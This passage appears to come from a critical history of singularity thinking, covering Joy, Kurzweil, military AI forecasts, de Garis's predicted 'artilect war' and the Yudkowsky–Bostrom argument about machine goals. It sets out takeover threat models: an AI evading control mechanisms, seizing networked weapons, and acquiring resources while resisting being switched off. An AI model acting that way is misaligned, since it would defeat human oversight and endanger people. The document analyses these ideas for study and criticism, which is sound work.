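This describes the later AI industry well, since private companies built the leading systems of the 2020s. But the contrast with government laboratories is too simple. The Pentagon had paid for much of the early research in AI before companies found markets for it, and Joy himself had once worked on a DARPA contract to put the Unix operating system on the internet.

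Joy did not believe that defences would protect people. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield, a kind of immune system for the living world, but Joy objected that it might attack what it was meant to protect. He expected shields against genetic engineering and robotics to arrive too late or to be as dangerous as the threat. He concluded that the remaining option was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

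Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which came before the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. This precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Joy saw that inspection would be even harder for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, because the same work has civilian and military uses. He proposed checks on companies and computer networks "on an unprecedented scale", new protection for trade secrets, and an ethical code under which scientists would report violations. Later calls to pause AI development raise the same enforcement problem.

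Joy's article caused an uproar. According to Kurzweil, the *New York Times* counted roughly ten thousand articles about it. In their reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid compared the argument to the 1950s, when enthusiasts forecast a small nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists forecast nuclear apocalypse. The comparison is a good warning against trusting either kind of forecaster, but it does not settle much about the danger, because the bombs were real even though home reactors were never practical.

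### Three levels of relinquishment

Kurzweil accepted much of Joy's account of the dangers, and says that in their public debates he often spent most of his time defending it. His own calculation about "grey goo", a mass of runaway nanobots that eats everything alive, is as frightening as anything in Joy's article. He assumes that living things contain 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and that a nanobot needs a million of them, so the nanobots would have to make 10³⁹ copies. That takes about 130 doublings. At 100 seconds each, they would finish in

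130 × 100 = 13,000 seconds ≈ 3.6 hours

Getting the amount of carbon wrong by a factor of a thousand would change this estimate by only about 17 minutes. In practice the nanobots would have to travel, which might take weeks. But an attacker could let them spread thinly and unnoticed first, then set off the last fifty doublings everywhere at once, which would take about an hour and a half. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that someone can build such a machine.

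Kurzweil disputed the remedy of giving technologies up, and he distinguished three levels of it. The most extreme was to give up technological progress altogether. He attributed this view to Kaczynski and, in a peaceful form, to the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who thought that people already had enough technology. Kurzweil argued that only a worldwide totalitarian government could enforce such a ban. Even then, he said, research would continue underground, and responsible scientists would lack the tools to build defences.

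Broad relinquishment would give up a whole field, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil objected that there is no single project for a government to cancel, because nanotechnology is the end result of a general trend towards smaller components, and people would reach it by hundreds of small steps, each harmless in itself. Like Joy, he found something in Kaczynski's writing that he could not dismiss. He quoted Kaczynski again, at first without naming him, as saying that medicine depends on chemistry, physics and computer science, so society cannot keep the good parts of technology and get rid of the bad.

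Kurzweil also thought a broad ban would be cruel to people the technology could help. He cited Golden Rice, which scientists had engineered to prevent a vitamin deficiency that was blinding half a million children a year, and blamed campaigners for delaying it by at least five years. This was a fair complaint against some opponents of genetic engineering, but not against Joy, who had written that Golden Rice was probably a good thing.

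Kurzweil supported the third level, fine-grained relinquishment, which bans particular capabilities and leaves the rest of a field alone. One example is a rule from the Foresight Institute, Drexler's organisation, against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment. Another is the "broadcast architecture", in which a nanobot must fetch its copying instructions from a secure central computer each time, so its owners can stop it. He also praised the biologists who paused gene-splicing research in 1975 until they had agreed on safety rules. He and Joy wrote a joint article in the *New York Times* criticising the publication of the genome of the 1918 flu virus.

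By then Kurzweil's and Joy's positions were close. Joy told Kurzweil by email that he had never wanted to ban whole fields. The main remaining question was how narrow a ban could be and still work. Kurzweil wanted two exceptions to the rule on replicating machines, one for space probes and one for a planetary immune system of nanobots that would hunt down dangerous ones. The second exception is very broad, since any government that wanted replicating machines could say they were for defence.

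### Does the computer-virus analogy work?

Kurzweil wanted to "greatly increase" spending on defences, and he asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly for antiviral medicine at first. He also wanted faster approval of new treatments and random blood tests to detect new diseases early. Joy feared that a technological immune system could attack its host. Kurzweil replied that people do get autoimmune diseases, but nobody would choose to live without an immune system. The comparison is limited because evolution tested the body's defences on countless animals, many of which died, while there is only one planet on which to test a technological immune system.

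Kurzweil's main evidence that defence can keep up was the response to computer viruses. People had worried that these self-replicating programs would destroy the networks they spread through. Programmers responded to each new virus as it appeared, and by 2005 the damage was a small fraction of what people gained from computers. They did this in an industry with no regulation and minimal certification. Some objected that computer viruses do not kill. Kurzweil replied that this strengthened his case, because more people are willing to release a non-lethal virus than a deadly one, and society puts less effort into stopping it.

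Joy had used the same example, computer viruses, to make the opposite point. He had worked on networks for 25 years, and he too described replication there as a "nuisance", but he thought physical replicators would be far worse.

There are good reasons to side with Joy. Programmers built their defences by trial and error, which Kurzweil says in the same chapter nobody can rely on against dangers that might end human life. He wanted defences to stay ahead of attacks, or at most "a quick step behind". Being a step behind is tolerable when the first victims can restore their files from a backup, but not when a plague kills nearly everyone it infects. His point that deadly viruses deter people also does little to answer Joy, who was worried about the few who would not be deterred. Kurzweil admits elsewhere that deterrence fails against attackers who are willing to die.

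Speed is another difference. A software company can send a repair to every customer within hours, but a vaccine must first go through trials and manufacturing. Kurzweil blamed regulation for much of this delay, and was encouraged by the SARS outbreak of 2003, when researchers sequenced the virus within 31 days. Covid-19 was a harder test of his view. The science was as fast as he had hoped, as scientists published the genome in January 2020 and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. But regulators in Europe and America authorised the first vaccines only in December, after more than a million people had died.

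Some software attacks have done more harm than the word "nuisance" suggests. In May 2017 a self-spreading program called WannaCry locked hundreds of thousands of computers around the world, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The attackers used a method that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost control of. Kurzweil had warned that the stakes would rise and that the struggle would never end, and he was right that the benefits of computers would remain much greater than the damage. The analogy holds up fairly well for software, but it provides little evidence about whether people could survive an engineered disease.

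### No defence against strong AI

In Kurzweil's plan, each technology protects people from the one before. Nanobots would end the threat from engineered viruses in the 2020s, and strong AI would later end the threat from hostile nanobots. But strong AI is more dangerous than either, and his plan includes no technology to protect people from it.

Kurzweil admits that the broadcast architecture works only because a nanobot is not intelligent enough to get round it, and that an intelligent machine would find a way. "Intelligence is inherently impossible to control," he writes, and he made the same point about superintelligence in his 2006 article. In a short section of his book on protection from "unfriendly" strong AI, he cites Yudkowsky's warning that nobody can recall a self-improving AI, so its designers must "get it right the first time". Kurzweil finds such work useful for discussion but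 says that no strategy available in 2005 could guarantee that an AI would have human values.

Kurzweil instead offers an open market, in which AI develops in small steps that each have to win acceptance from customers, and the merger of humans with AI. He argues that strong AI will be inside human bodies and brains, so "it will reflect our values because it will be us". He therefore thinks the best preparation is to encourage liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now, though he admits that this advice is vague.

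The market argument is weak. Customers can reject a product they see behaving badly, but they cannot easily judge how it will behave once it is much cleverer than they are. Vinge had already argued that competition would favour machines with fewer restraints. A problem with the merger argument is that human values include cruelty and greed. Kurzweil says that the singularity will amplify people's destructive inclinations, and that people do not agree on what their values should be. Most importantly, the argument works only if the merger has happened by the time strong AI arrives, because an AI that came first would not be "us".

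Kurzweil's remaining optimism rests on comparing progress with attempts to stop it. He thought progress would relieve an enormous amount of suffering, that nobody could stop it without tyranny, and that trying to stop it would leave the technology to the least responsible people. All of that could be true and the outcome could still be terrible. Joy quotes him as giving humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through".

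### What became of the promises

Kurzweil's dates make it possible to check his forecasts, at least roughly.

| Forecast | Kurzweil's date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches his estimate for the brain (10¹⁶ calculations per second) | 2010 | met in 2011 |
| $1,000 buys the same amount of computing | 2019 | missed by a wide margin |
| Society feels the full effects of the genetics revolution | 2020 | missed, despite some gene therapies |
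| Main breakthroughs in nanotechnology | about 2025 | missed |
| Nanobots protect people from engineered viruses | 2020s | no sign of them |
| Human-level AI | 2029 | not yet due |
| The singularity | 2045 | not yet due |

Kurzweil's forecasts were most accurate on computing, though some were too optimistic about timing. In 2019 a graphics card that cost about $1,000 performed roughly 10¹³ standard calculations per second, a thousandth of his target, though it could do more at lower precision. His forecast for AI looks far better now than it did to most people in 2005, but he was wrong about how AI would be developed. Developers built the language models of the 2020s without a complete map of the brain, training them mainly on vast amounts of human writing.

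Medicine was the biggest disappointment. In 2005 Kurzweil described Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib as exciting, and noted that the company was spending a record billion dollars to test it. Pfizer abandoned the drug in December 2006 because more patients were dying with it than without it. More computing would not have shortened the trial much, since researchers had to wait to see how patients fared. Life expectancy in rich countries has risen by only a few years since 2005. Clean energy went better. Solar panels became far cheaper, but mostly because manufacturers improved ordinary silicon panels and made more of them.

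Kurzweil has dropped very few of his predictions. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he still predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He also still expects nanobots to connect brains to computers, but now in the 2030s.

The heads of AI companies now make the movement's promises about health and wealth. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicts in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thinks this could defeat most cancers and nearly all natural infectious diseases, and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He also hopes for rapid growth in poor countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI promises great gains in science and abundant intelligence and energy in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), an essay whose title uses the movement's own word.

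Amodei is more careful than Kurzweil about what intelligence can do. He points out that experiments take time, data may be missing, and clinical trials and laws slow things down, so he expects a few years to bring decades of progress, not thousands of years of it. These are still forecasts by people who sell AI. The best evidence for them so far comes from research tools, especially AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes and won its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists use it widely, but it speeds up only one stage of research and does not produce cures by itself.

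AI companies now rarely promise that humans will merge with AI. Amodei thinks that uploading a mind is possible in principle but does not expect it in the period he describes. He imagines advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a workforce separate from the people it serves. Kurzweil expected strong AI to share human values because it would be part of human beings. A company that keeps its AI in a data centre has to find another way to give it good values.

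## What the movement wrote about military AI

Kurzweil hoped that customers would steer AI towards human values by accepting some products and refusing others. The US Army, which he advised on research, was one possible customer. Good, Vinge and Moravec had said very little about soldiers, so Kurzweil's statements between 1993 and 2005 are the best guide to what a leading member of the movement expected armies to do with AI. He thought AI would make war more precise and less deadly. Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, expected a war over AI that would kill billions. By 2009, a blogger who followed the movement was asking what the armed robots in Iraq might turn into.

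### Kurzweil's first forecast

In *May the Smartest Machine Win*, a 1993 installment of his *Library Journal* column "Futurecast", Kurzweil took the Gulf War of 1991 as proof that computers now decided wars. General Norman Schwarzkopf had won praise for his flanking attack, but Kurzweil thought the allied forces could have moved in any direction and still won. He credited the engineers at the Pentagon's contractors.

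He also argued that a missile that recognises mountains, lakes and buildings on its way to a target does less harm to the people who live nearby. He described Iraqi civilian casualties as "remarkably light" and contrasted them with the results of American bombing in Vietnam. However, most of the bombs that allied aircraft dropped on Iraq in 1991 were unguided, which weakens the example.

Kurzweil then predicted that, several decades into the twenty-first century, missiles and robot planes would launch from almost anywhere on Earth, or from space, and find their own targets. Tanks and ships would be too slow to survive unless intelligent weapons defended them. Planes would have no pilots, partly because the human body cannot survive the sharpest turns. When two intelligent weapons met, they would use all their tactics within seconds or even milliseconds, and the one with better electronics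 and software would win.

He thought this would need a more advanced kind of AI than chess did. By 1993 only one or two dozen people could still beat the best chess computers, which worked mainly by examining enormous numbers of moves and replies. A weapon in combat would also have to recognise patterns, form abstract ideas and work out its own tactics.

As a child, Kurzweil read a story about a civilisation that settled its conflicts by playing chess. He thought war might come to resemble this, with two societies letting their machines fight, preferably somewhere remote such as outer space. The loser would have to submit because it had no machines left to defend it.

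But people whose machines have lost may refuse to accept the result. Iraqi insurgents kept fighting for years after their country's army collapsed in 2003. The winner then has to give up its gains or use force against people, so a battle between machines spares the losing side's population only if that population gives in. Kurzweil saw part of this problem. He warned that weapons might not fight only other weapons, and that some strategists would keep holding large civilian populations hostage. He also noted that nuclear missiles depended on computers to reach their targets, so computing had helped make a worldwide catastrophe possible.

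### A seat on the Army's advisory group

By 2005 Kurzweil was one of five members of the Army Science Advisory Group, which advised the US Army on its research priorities. He says in *The Singularity Is Near* that the group's briefings, discussions and recommendations were confidential, so readers cannot tell what he advised or whether the Army followed his advice. The book's section on warfare describes only the general directions he could share, and much of it repeats the military's own plans without criticism.

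The largest of these plans was the Future Combat System, which the Army intended to introduce in the 2010s. John Parmentola, the Army official who worked with the advisory group, described it as "smaller, lighter, faster, more lethal, and smarter". A brigade of about 2,500 soldiers would have about 3,300 "platforms", each with its own computing power. The platforms would share a network with no central hub, so that an enemy could not disable it with one attack. The Army also wanted to cut each soldier's load from about 100 pounds to 40, with "robotic mules" carrying some of the equipment.

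Other military programmes were more ambitious. Project Alpha, part of the US Joint Forces Command, imagined a "largely robotic" force in 2025. Its machines would range from nanobots to large aircraft, and some would have full autonomy within the limits of a mission. The Office of Naval Research was working towards robots that could organise themselves into swarms in the water, on the ground and in the air, under human commanders. In 2003 DARPA announced that 120 robots would get software that imitated the organised behaviour of insects.

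In December 2004 Kurzweil gave a keynote speech, "Warfighting in the 21st Century", at the Army Science Conference in Florida. Two months later, Ball (2005) interviewed him for *Nature*'s news service (*Robot wars*). Kurzweil's answers are more personal than the section in the book and include his most specific forecasts.

### Why weapons would make their own decisions

Kurzweil's simplest argument was for taking people out of vehicles. An aircraft without a crew needs no life-support system, so it can be smaller, and it can fly riskier missions without endangering a crew. The pilot can control it from a virtual-reality room far away. Kurzweil saw the armed Predator as an early example.

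A remotely controlled weapon needs a secure radio link, even if it makes no decisions of its own. In his 1993 column, Kurzweil worried that an enemy might use that link to take control of a robot aircraft. Although Kurzweil did not say so, this is a reason to give the aircraft more autonomy, since a machine that can finish its mission alone depends less on the link.

He argued for autonomy mainly from numbers. As weapons became smaller and more numerous, he wrote, it "won't be desirable or feasible" for people to control each one. He was thinking of "smart dust", sensors not much bigger than a pinhead that aircraft could drop on enemy territory by the million. Suppose that a brigade of 2,500 soldiers released one million of them. Each soldier would have 400 to supervise, and in an eight-hour shift each device would get

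8 × 3,600 ÷ 400 = 72 seconds

of human attention, even if the soldiers did nothing else.

Nobody could steer each device in such a swarm individually. But an officer could still approve each attack, because a million sensors may find only a few targets. The argument from numbers therefore supports machines that move and search by themselves more than autonomous weapons. Kurzweil's 1993 argument from speed is a better reason to remove the officer, since nobody can approve a shot within milliseconds. However, it applies mostly to defence against other fast machines, which is what the C-RAM gun is for. An army attacking a building usually has more time to decide.

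Ball asked whether military leaders would give machines this freedom. Kurzweil compared it to the growing use of special forces, whose members already made important decisions on the ground. He admitted "a hesitancy" about giving machines tactical authority, but thought the line between strategy and tactics would move as the machines improved. He said that in twenty years a commander would probably tell her swarm to "Take that hill" and leave the details to it.

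Those details may include whether the people on the hill are soldiers, whether they are trying to surrender, and how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in taking it. An officer who gives the same order to a platoon can rely on the soldiers to know the laws of war, and a court can punish them if they break those laws. Critics of autonomous weapons later focused on this difference between soldiers and machines. Kurzweil treated it as a question of competence, so he expected better software to settle it.

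### Fewer deaths and fewer wars

Kurzweil told Ball that American deaths in the Gulf War, the Balkans and Iraq were on the order of a thousand, compared with about 100,000 in Vietnam. (The usual figure for Vietnam is about 58,000.) He thought television hid this improvement. In the Second World War a single battle could cause tens of thousands of casualties, and people at home saw only a grainy newsreel weeks later. In his book he saw a similar trend in civilian deaths, which numbered about fifty million in that war.

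Precision is only one possible reason that American deaths fell. The United States fought for much longer in Vietnam, with far more troops, and military medicine and body armour improved greatly afterwards. Kurzweil made his count less than two years into the Iraq war, which eventually killed about 4,500 American troops. His figures for these wars leave out the Iraqi dead.

The comparison for civilians has a different problem. Precise weapons protect civilians only if the people using them want to, and many of the civilians who died in the Second World War were victims of genocide, deliberate starvation or the intentional bombing of cities. Better aim would not have saved them, because the people in command meant to kill them.

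Kurzweil also thought technology would prevent some wars. He argued that the internet and other decentralised networks spread democracy, and that wars between states should become rarer because democracies tend not to fight one another. He credited electronic communication with much of the rise in the number of democracies, from about twenty after the Second World War to more than a hundred. He said that fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers did more to defeat the Soviet coup of 1991 than Boris Yeltsin did by standing on a tank.

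He expected future enemies to be mostly small groups looking for weak points in a country's infrastructure. He thought decentralisation would help here too, because people who met online and got their electricity from small local sources would offer terrorists fewer targets. He still saw engineered viruses as a danger.

Kurzweil's military forecasts fit badly with this hope. He wrote that swarms of "essentially invisible spies" could watch every square inch of enemy territory and identify every person in it. A dictator could use the same swarm at home to find anyone with a fax machine. Elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil himself asked who would control the nanobots, and predicted that by the 2020s governments would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor software running inside people's brains. He hoped political oversight would prevent abuse, but such oversight only helps people who already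 live in a democracy.

### The forecasts and their dates

Kurzweil usually gave dates as a number of years or decades ahead, so the calendar years in the table are counted from 2005. The table leaves out the robotic force of 2025 and the Future Combat System, because those were the military's plans.

| Kurzweil's forecast | When he expected it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Laser and particle-beam weapons are perfected | within a few decades of 1993 | 1993 column |
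| Flying weapons are highly self-reliant, and geography has almost no strategic importance | several decades into the 21st century | 1993 column |
| Devices the size of dust particles can carry out reconnaissance | before the end of the decade | 2005 book |
| Swarms of tiny devices can carry out attacks | in a decade (2015) | 2005 interview |
| A commander tells a swarm to "Take that hill" | in 20 years (2025) | 2005 interview |
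| Machine intelligence matches human intelligence | within 25 years (2030) | 2005 interview |
| Cyberwarfare becomes the central military issue | late 2030s and 2040s | 2005 book |
| Machine intelligence predominates and characterises military power | within 50 years (2055) | 2005 interview |

The last forecast covers strategy and decision-making as well as weapons. In 1993 he wrote that people would remain the underlying cause of military success for about another half century, because they would create the technology. By 2005 he expected machines to match people in half that time.

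### The missing chapter on armies and strong AI

Kurzweil predicted that nanotechnology would make larger weapons obsolete, and that an enemy could defend itself only with nanotechnology of its own. He expected weapons that copied themselves to be even more capable, but wrote that this "introduces grave dangers", which he said he would discuss in chapter 8, on the perils of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

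In Chapter 8, Kurzweil writes at length about runaway nanobots but very little about armies that might want them. He says that self-replication is "likely to find extensive military applications", and gives this as one reason people will build replicating machines even though safer designs exist. He doesn't explain how a ban on such machines could hold if each army expected its enemy to break it.

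Kurzweil says even less about strong AI. In the section on warfare, he writes that once machine intelligence catches up with human intelligence, "many more systems will be fully autonomous". In chapter 8, he says that nobody can reliably control an intelligence greater than their own. Together these claims imply that armies will give weapons to minds that nobody can reliably control, but Kurzweil does not draw this conclusion, and chapter 8 does not discuss armies using strong AI.

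His two safeguards, the open market and the merger of people with AI, would not help much either, because the public cannot reject a secret weapon and robot weapons are meant to keep people out of them.

Kurzweil gives one piece of military advice in Chapter 8. He writes that governments cannot always wait for clear signs of hostile intent before they act against terrorists or the states that support them, because a nuclear explosion can destroy a city in seconds and a self-replicating pathogen could destroy civilisation in days or weeks. Hugo de Garis thought that some people would eventually apply this reasoning to anyone who tried to build a superintelligence.

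### De Garis's war over AI

De Garis designed artificial brains for a living. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he wrote that his team in Brussels was starting to build one with nearly 100 million artificial neurons. He called the superintelligences he expected to follow "artilects", short for artificial intellects.

He based his expectations on the physical limits of computing. De Garis, in *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper that summarises his 2005 book of the same name, estimates that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and that each connection carries about 10 bits a second:

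10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits per second

He thought a hand-held computer that stored one bit on each atom could reach 10⁴⁰, a trillion trillion times as much. In his 2001 essay he conceded that speed and size do not guarantee intelligence, but he expected the missing knowledge to come from neuroscience.

De Garis predicted that two main camps would form. "Cosmists" would want to build artilects and would treat this almost as a religion, because they would see it as creating the next stage of evolution. "Terrans" would oppose building them, because artilects might decide people were pests and exterminate them. A third group, "Cyborgs", would want to turn themselves into artilects, but Terrans would see little difference between them and the Cosmists.

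In 1997 de Garis had seemed to expect a less violent ending. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), a post to the Extropians' email list about an interview with him, describes the Cosmists escaping into space and leaving the Earth to the Terrans. Finney noticed that this was close to Moravec's future.

The later version ends in war because neither side can safely wait. Terrans would believe that the only way to remove the risk of extinction was never to build an artilect. If the Cosmists went ahead, Terrans would think it better to kill a few million of them than to let billions of people die. They would have to strike before artilects existed, because people would lose any fight against them. The Cosmists would know this and arm themselves. De Garis expected the conflict to start with the murder of company bosses and sabotage at robot factories, then grow into a coup, a purge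 and a world war.

A rough calculation shows both the appeal of the Terrans' reasoning and what is wrong with it. Suppose that there are eight billion people and that killing five million Cosmists would certainly prevent artilects. If only the number of deaths matters, the killing saves lives on average whenever the chance that artilects would exterminate everyone is greater than

5 million ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 1,600

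But if the Cosmists are armed, and the attack starts a war that kills four billion people, the chance must exceed one in two. De Garis says the Cosmists will be ready, so the Terrans would have good reason not to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice during the Cold War, and neither struck first. The Terrans could also try laws, inspections or limits on computer chips, which would lead to far fewer deaths.

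### What armies do in de Garis's story

De Garis had to explain why nobody would stop artilects before the two camps went to war, and part of his explanation was the arms industry. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), an early draft of the book, predicts growing rivalry between the United States and China over the next half century. It argues that neither country's defence minister could let the other have more intelligent robot soldiers, so both governments would pay for research, and the results would later spread to commercial products. This applies Vinge's argument about competition to two specific countries. De Garis repeated it in 2008 while working in China, where he directed a four-year project to build an artificial brain for three million yuan, then a little over $400,000.

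The timeline of his story conflicts with his argument that rivalry between China and the United States would make artilects impossible to stop. In the 2008 paper, the Terrans begin their purge by seizing a global government, which he thinks will probably exist by the middle of the century. Such a government would end that rivalry, and it could regulate research everywhere without killing anyone.

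Hugo de Garis did not expect robot soldiers to rebel. In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he rejects the "Terminator scenario" of humans against machines because he thinks people will become alarmed before the machines are very clever. This assumes that machines improve slowly enough for political parties to form around the issue. If Vinge was right that everything could change within a month or two, neither a Terran party nor a Terran army would have time to form.

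De Garis also considered whether everyone could avoid the war by becoming artilects one step at a time, an idea close to Kurzweil's merger. He called this naive because it would work only if everyone changed at the same rate, and millions or perhaps billions of people would refuse. He also calculated that even a cubic millimetre of artilect material in the brain would make a person billions of trillions of times more powerful than an ordinary human, so he thought a small upgrade was impossible. His numbers are very speculative, but he had a good point about people who refuse, since Kurzweil had imagined machines looking after them and had not asked whether they might fight.

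De Garis had divided loyalties. In 2001 he wrote that a single artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings, and that failing to build one would be a greater tragedy than human extinction. He admitted that this sounded monstrous. He still wanted to warn people so they could choose to stop the work, but he thought it should continue for about thirty more years because it would be very useful. By then, by his own account, brain-based computing would be an enormous industry with powerful military backing, and so much harder to stop.

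He often asked his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, and they usually split with between 40 and 60 per cent on each side. He took this as a sign that a bitter conflict was coming. But he also said that most of the voters were, like him, torn between the two sides, which weakens his prediction because people do not usually kill over an opinion they are unsure of.

### Would the war kill billions?

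De Garis forecasts "gigadeath", meaning deaths in the billions. He reaches this figure by extending a graph of deaths in the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million).

The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. From 1815 to 1945 is 130 years, and the number of deaths rises 50 to 100 times. Another 130 years of the same growth gives, for 2075:

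- low estimate: 50 million × 50 = 2.5 billion
- high estimate: 100 million × 100 = 10 billion

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Historians usually estimate that the Napoleonic Wars killed several million people. Starting with five million deaths instead of one million lowers the forecast for 2075 to between 500 million and 2 billion. The graph also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864 and probably killed at least 20 million people. If it were included, the graph would show no increase in the death toll of the deadliest wars in the half century before 1918.

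The years since 1945 fit the graph even worse. Sixty-five years is half of 130, so by 2010 the deaths in a major war should have grown 7 to 10 times, to between 350 million and a billion. No war since 1945 has killed anywhere near that many people. De Garis could correctly reply that the graph shows what a major war would do if it happened, and that a nuclear war during the Cold War might well have killed hundreds of millions. But the reason is the number of nuclear warheads, which is obvious without the graph. The graph also doesn't show whether people will go to war over AI.

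De Garis also cites the number of deaths from all political causes in the twentieth century. He put it at 200 million in 2001 and at 300 million in 2008. He cites no source in either text, and a total for a hundred years of wars, purges and genocides is a poor basis for estimating how many people one war would kill.

Kurzweil and de Garis drew opposite conclusions from the history of war because they chose different periods. De Garis saw deaths rising from Napoleon's time to 1945, while Kurzweil saw them falling from the world wars to Iraq. Each assumed that his trend would continue, but a few very large wars account for most of the deaths in either series, and one more could quickly reverse Kurzweil's trend.

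### Armed robots and the singularity in 2009

By 2009 the United States had thousands of robots in the field, so people who followed the singularity could write about machines that already existed. Defenders of armed robots often argued that the robots' mistakes would be acceptable if they were no worse than those of human soldiers. Critics worried that robots would make governments less restrained in using force.

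Even if the defenders are right about mistakes, the critics' worry can matter more. A robot that is no worse than a human can still make war deadlier if governments send more missions. Suppose a robot makes half as many fatal mistakes per mission as a soldier, but a government sends three times as many missions because none of its own people are at risk. The number of victims then rises by half.

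Nikola Danaylov, who ran a blog about the singularity, linked the robots in Iraq directly to superintelligence. In the last of his five *Dawn of the Kill-Bots* posts, Danaylov (2009) argued that the danger to humanity came from armies arming robots at the same time as the revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and that arming them was not enough of a threat by itself. He thought the crude, lightly armed robots in Iraq and Afghanistan might become something very different.

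Danaylov accepted much of Kurzweil's picture of the future but thought war could ruin it. A large enough war could delay the singularity or, by killing everyone, prevent it. A war between people and AI could also stop the two from merging, which would leave humanity extinct or subservient. He thought that the better people armed and trained their machines, the more likely the machines would one day be able to destroy the human race, whether or not they wanted to.

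He also discussed a war between people over AI, much like the one de Garis had described. He imagined a worldwide rebellion against the machines and their supporters, perhaps led by an alliance of Muslim, Christian and Jewish fundamentalists. He suggested that some people in such a world might come to see the Unabomber as a hero. He offered no evidence that such an alliance was forming, and said he was trying to raise the issue, not to recommend a policy.

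Danaylov doesn't explain how a remote-controlled robot with a machine gun leads to an armed superintelligence. Armies might get used to giving machines more freedom, since each small step that goes well makes the next seem safer, as Kurzweil's moving line between strategy and tactics suggests. Or a hostile AI could take over robots that people had already built, much as Kurzweil feared a human enemy might. The AI could do this only if the weapons were on a network it could reach, so an army could reduce the danger by keeping them off such networks. But the Army's planned Future Combat System would have connected every soldier and machine.

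Some people closer to the movement's institutions were more optimistic. James Canton, a forecaster who described himself as a founding member of Singularity University, told the trade website Army Technology that there would be "micro wars between robot armies" within twenty years. People would control some of the robots, and others would be autonomous. He liked robots because they were expendable and, he thought, more objective than people. He also expected robots to be able to become more intelligent than humans in that time, and to operate weapons that people could not. The only danger he saw was that robots might some day use those weapons against people.

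## Yudkowsky and Bostrom: the danger lies in the machine's goals

De Garis and Danaylov feared wars over intelligent machines or against them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom thought a machine with no weapons and no ill will could kill everyone if its designers gave it the wrong goal. Yudkowsky reached this view only after several years of trying to bring about the singularity as quickly as possible.

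### From speed to safety

As a teenager, Yudkowsky believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what was right. He thought nobody would have to give it good goals, so the most useful thing was to build it soon. When the Singularity Institute began in 2000, its purpose was to speed up the development of AI. Yudkowsky also wanted AI to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because he thought a war fought with nanotechnology might destroy the world.

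In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) calls his early belief a "huge philosophical blunder". He made it at sixteen and did not admit the problem until twenty, the age at which he founded the institute. In September 2000 he put aside a paper on how to build an AI to write a "small subpaper" on how to make one friendly. The following April, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* that the subpaper had grown to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the paper.

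In June he published the finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which still argues for speed. He reasoned that faster computers would make it easier to build an AI but not to give it good goals, so the longer careful researchers waited, the less skill a careless one would need to build one. He was also fairly confident of success. He expected a project to put at least ten times as much effort into the rest of the AI as into its friendliness, and hoped to look back one day and say that "we never came close to losing".

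By 2004 Yudkowsky had lost that confidence. He described wiping out humanity as the easier problem, and finding a kind of goal that would not kill everyone as "the hard part". He wrote that the Earth "is scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces" on an unknown date.

Yudkowsky's texts show that the institute's aim changed gradually, beginning within months of its founding, although some histories date the change to 2005, when it moved to Silicon Valley. The institute kept part of its first plan, since in 2004 Yudkowsky still hoped that it would build the first superintelligence. He still thought the institute was in a race, but by then he worried most about other AI researchers.

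### Why a harmless goal can be dangerous

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both rejected the film version of the danger, in which machines come to hate people or resent being slaves. Yudkowsky argued that hatred, selfishness and the wish to dominate are complicated products of human evolution, and would no more appear in a computer program by accident than pizzas would grow on palm trees. Their own argument has five steps:

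1. Intelligence and goals are separate. A machine can be very good at getting what it is after without caring about anything that people care about.
2. Whatever the goal is, a machine can usually achieve more of it with more energy, materials and computing power, and by staying switched on.
3. A capable machine will therefore seek these things as a means to its goal, unless the goal itself gives it a reason not to.
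4. People need the same resources, and they may try to switch the machine off.
5. If the machine is much more capable than people are, they will lose.

Bostrom later named the first step the orthogonality thesis. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. This is enough for the argument because it rules out Yudkowsky's teenage hope that intelligence would guarantee good behaviour.

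In the best-known illustration, from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky had used a similar example in 2001, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it converts the solar system into computers to work on it. In his later chapter on AI and global risk, he wrote that the machine need not hate you to harm you, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

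The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro worked out the second and third steps in the most detail. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) lists tendencies he expected in almost any sufficiently advanced AI. He calls them "drives" because they will appear unless the designers counteract them. His main example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess.

| Drive | Why the chess robot would have it |
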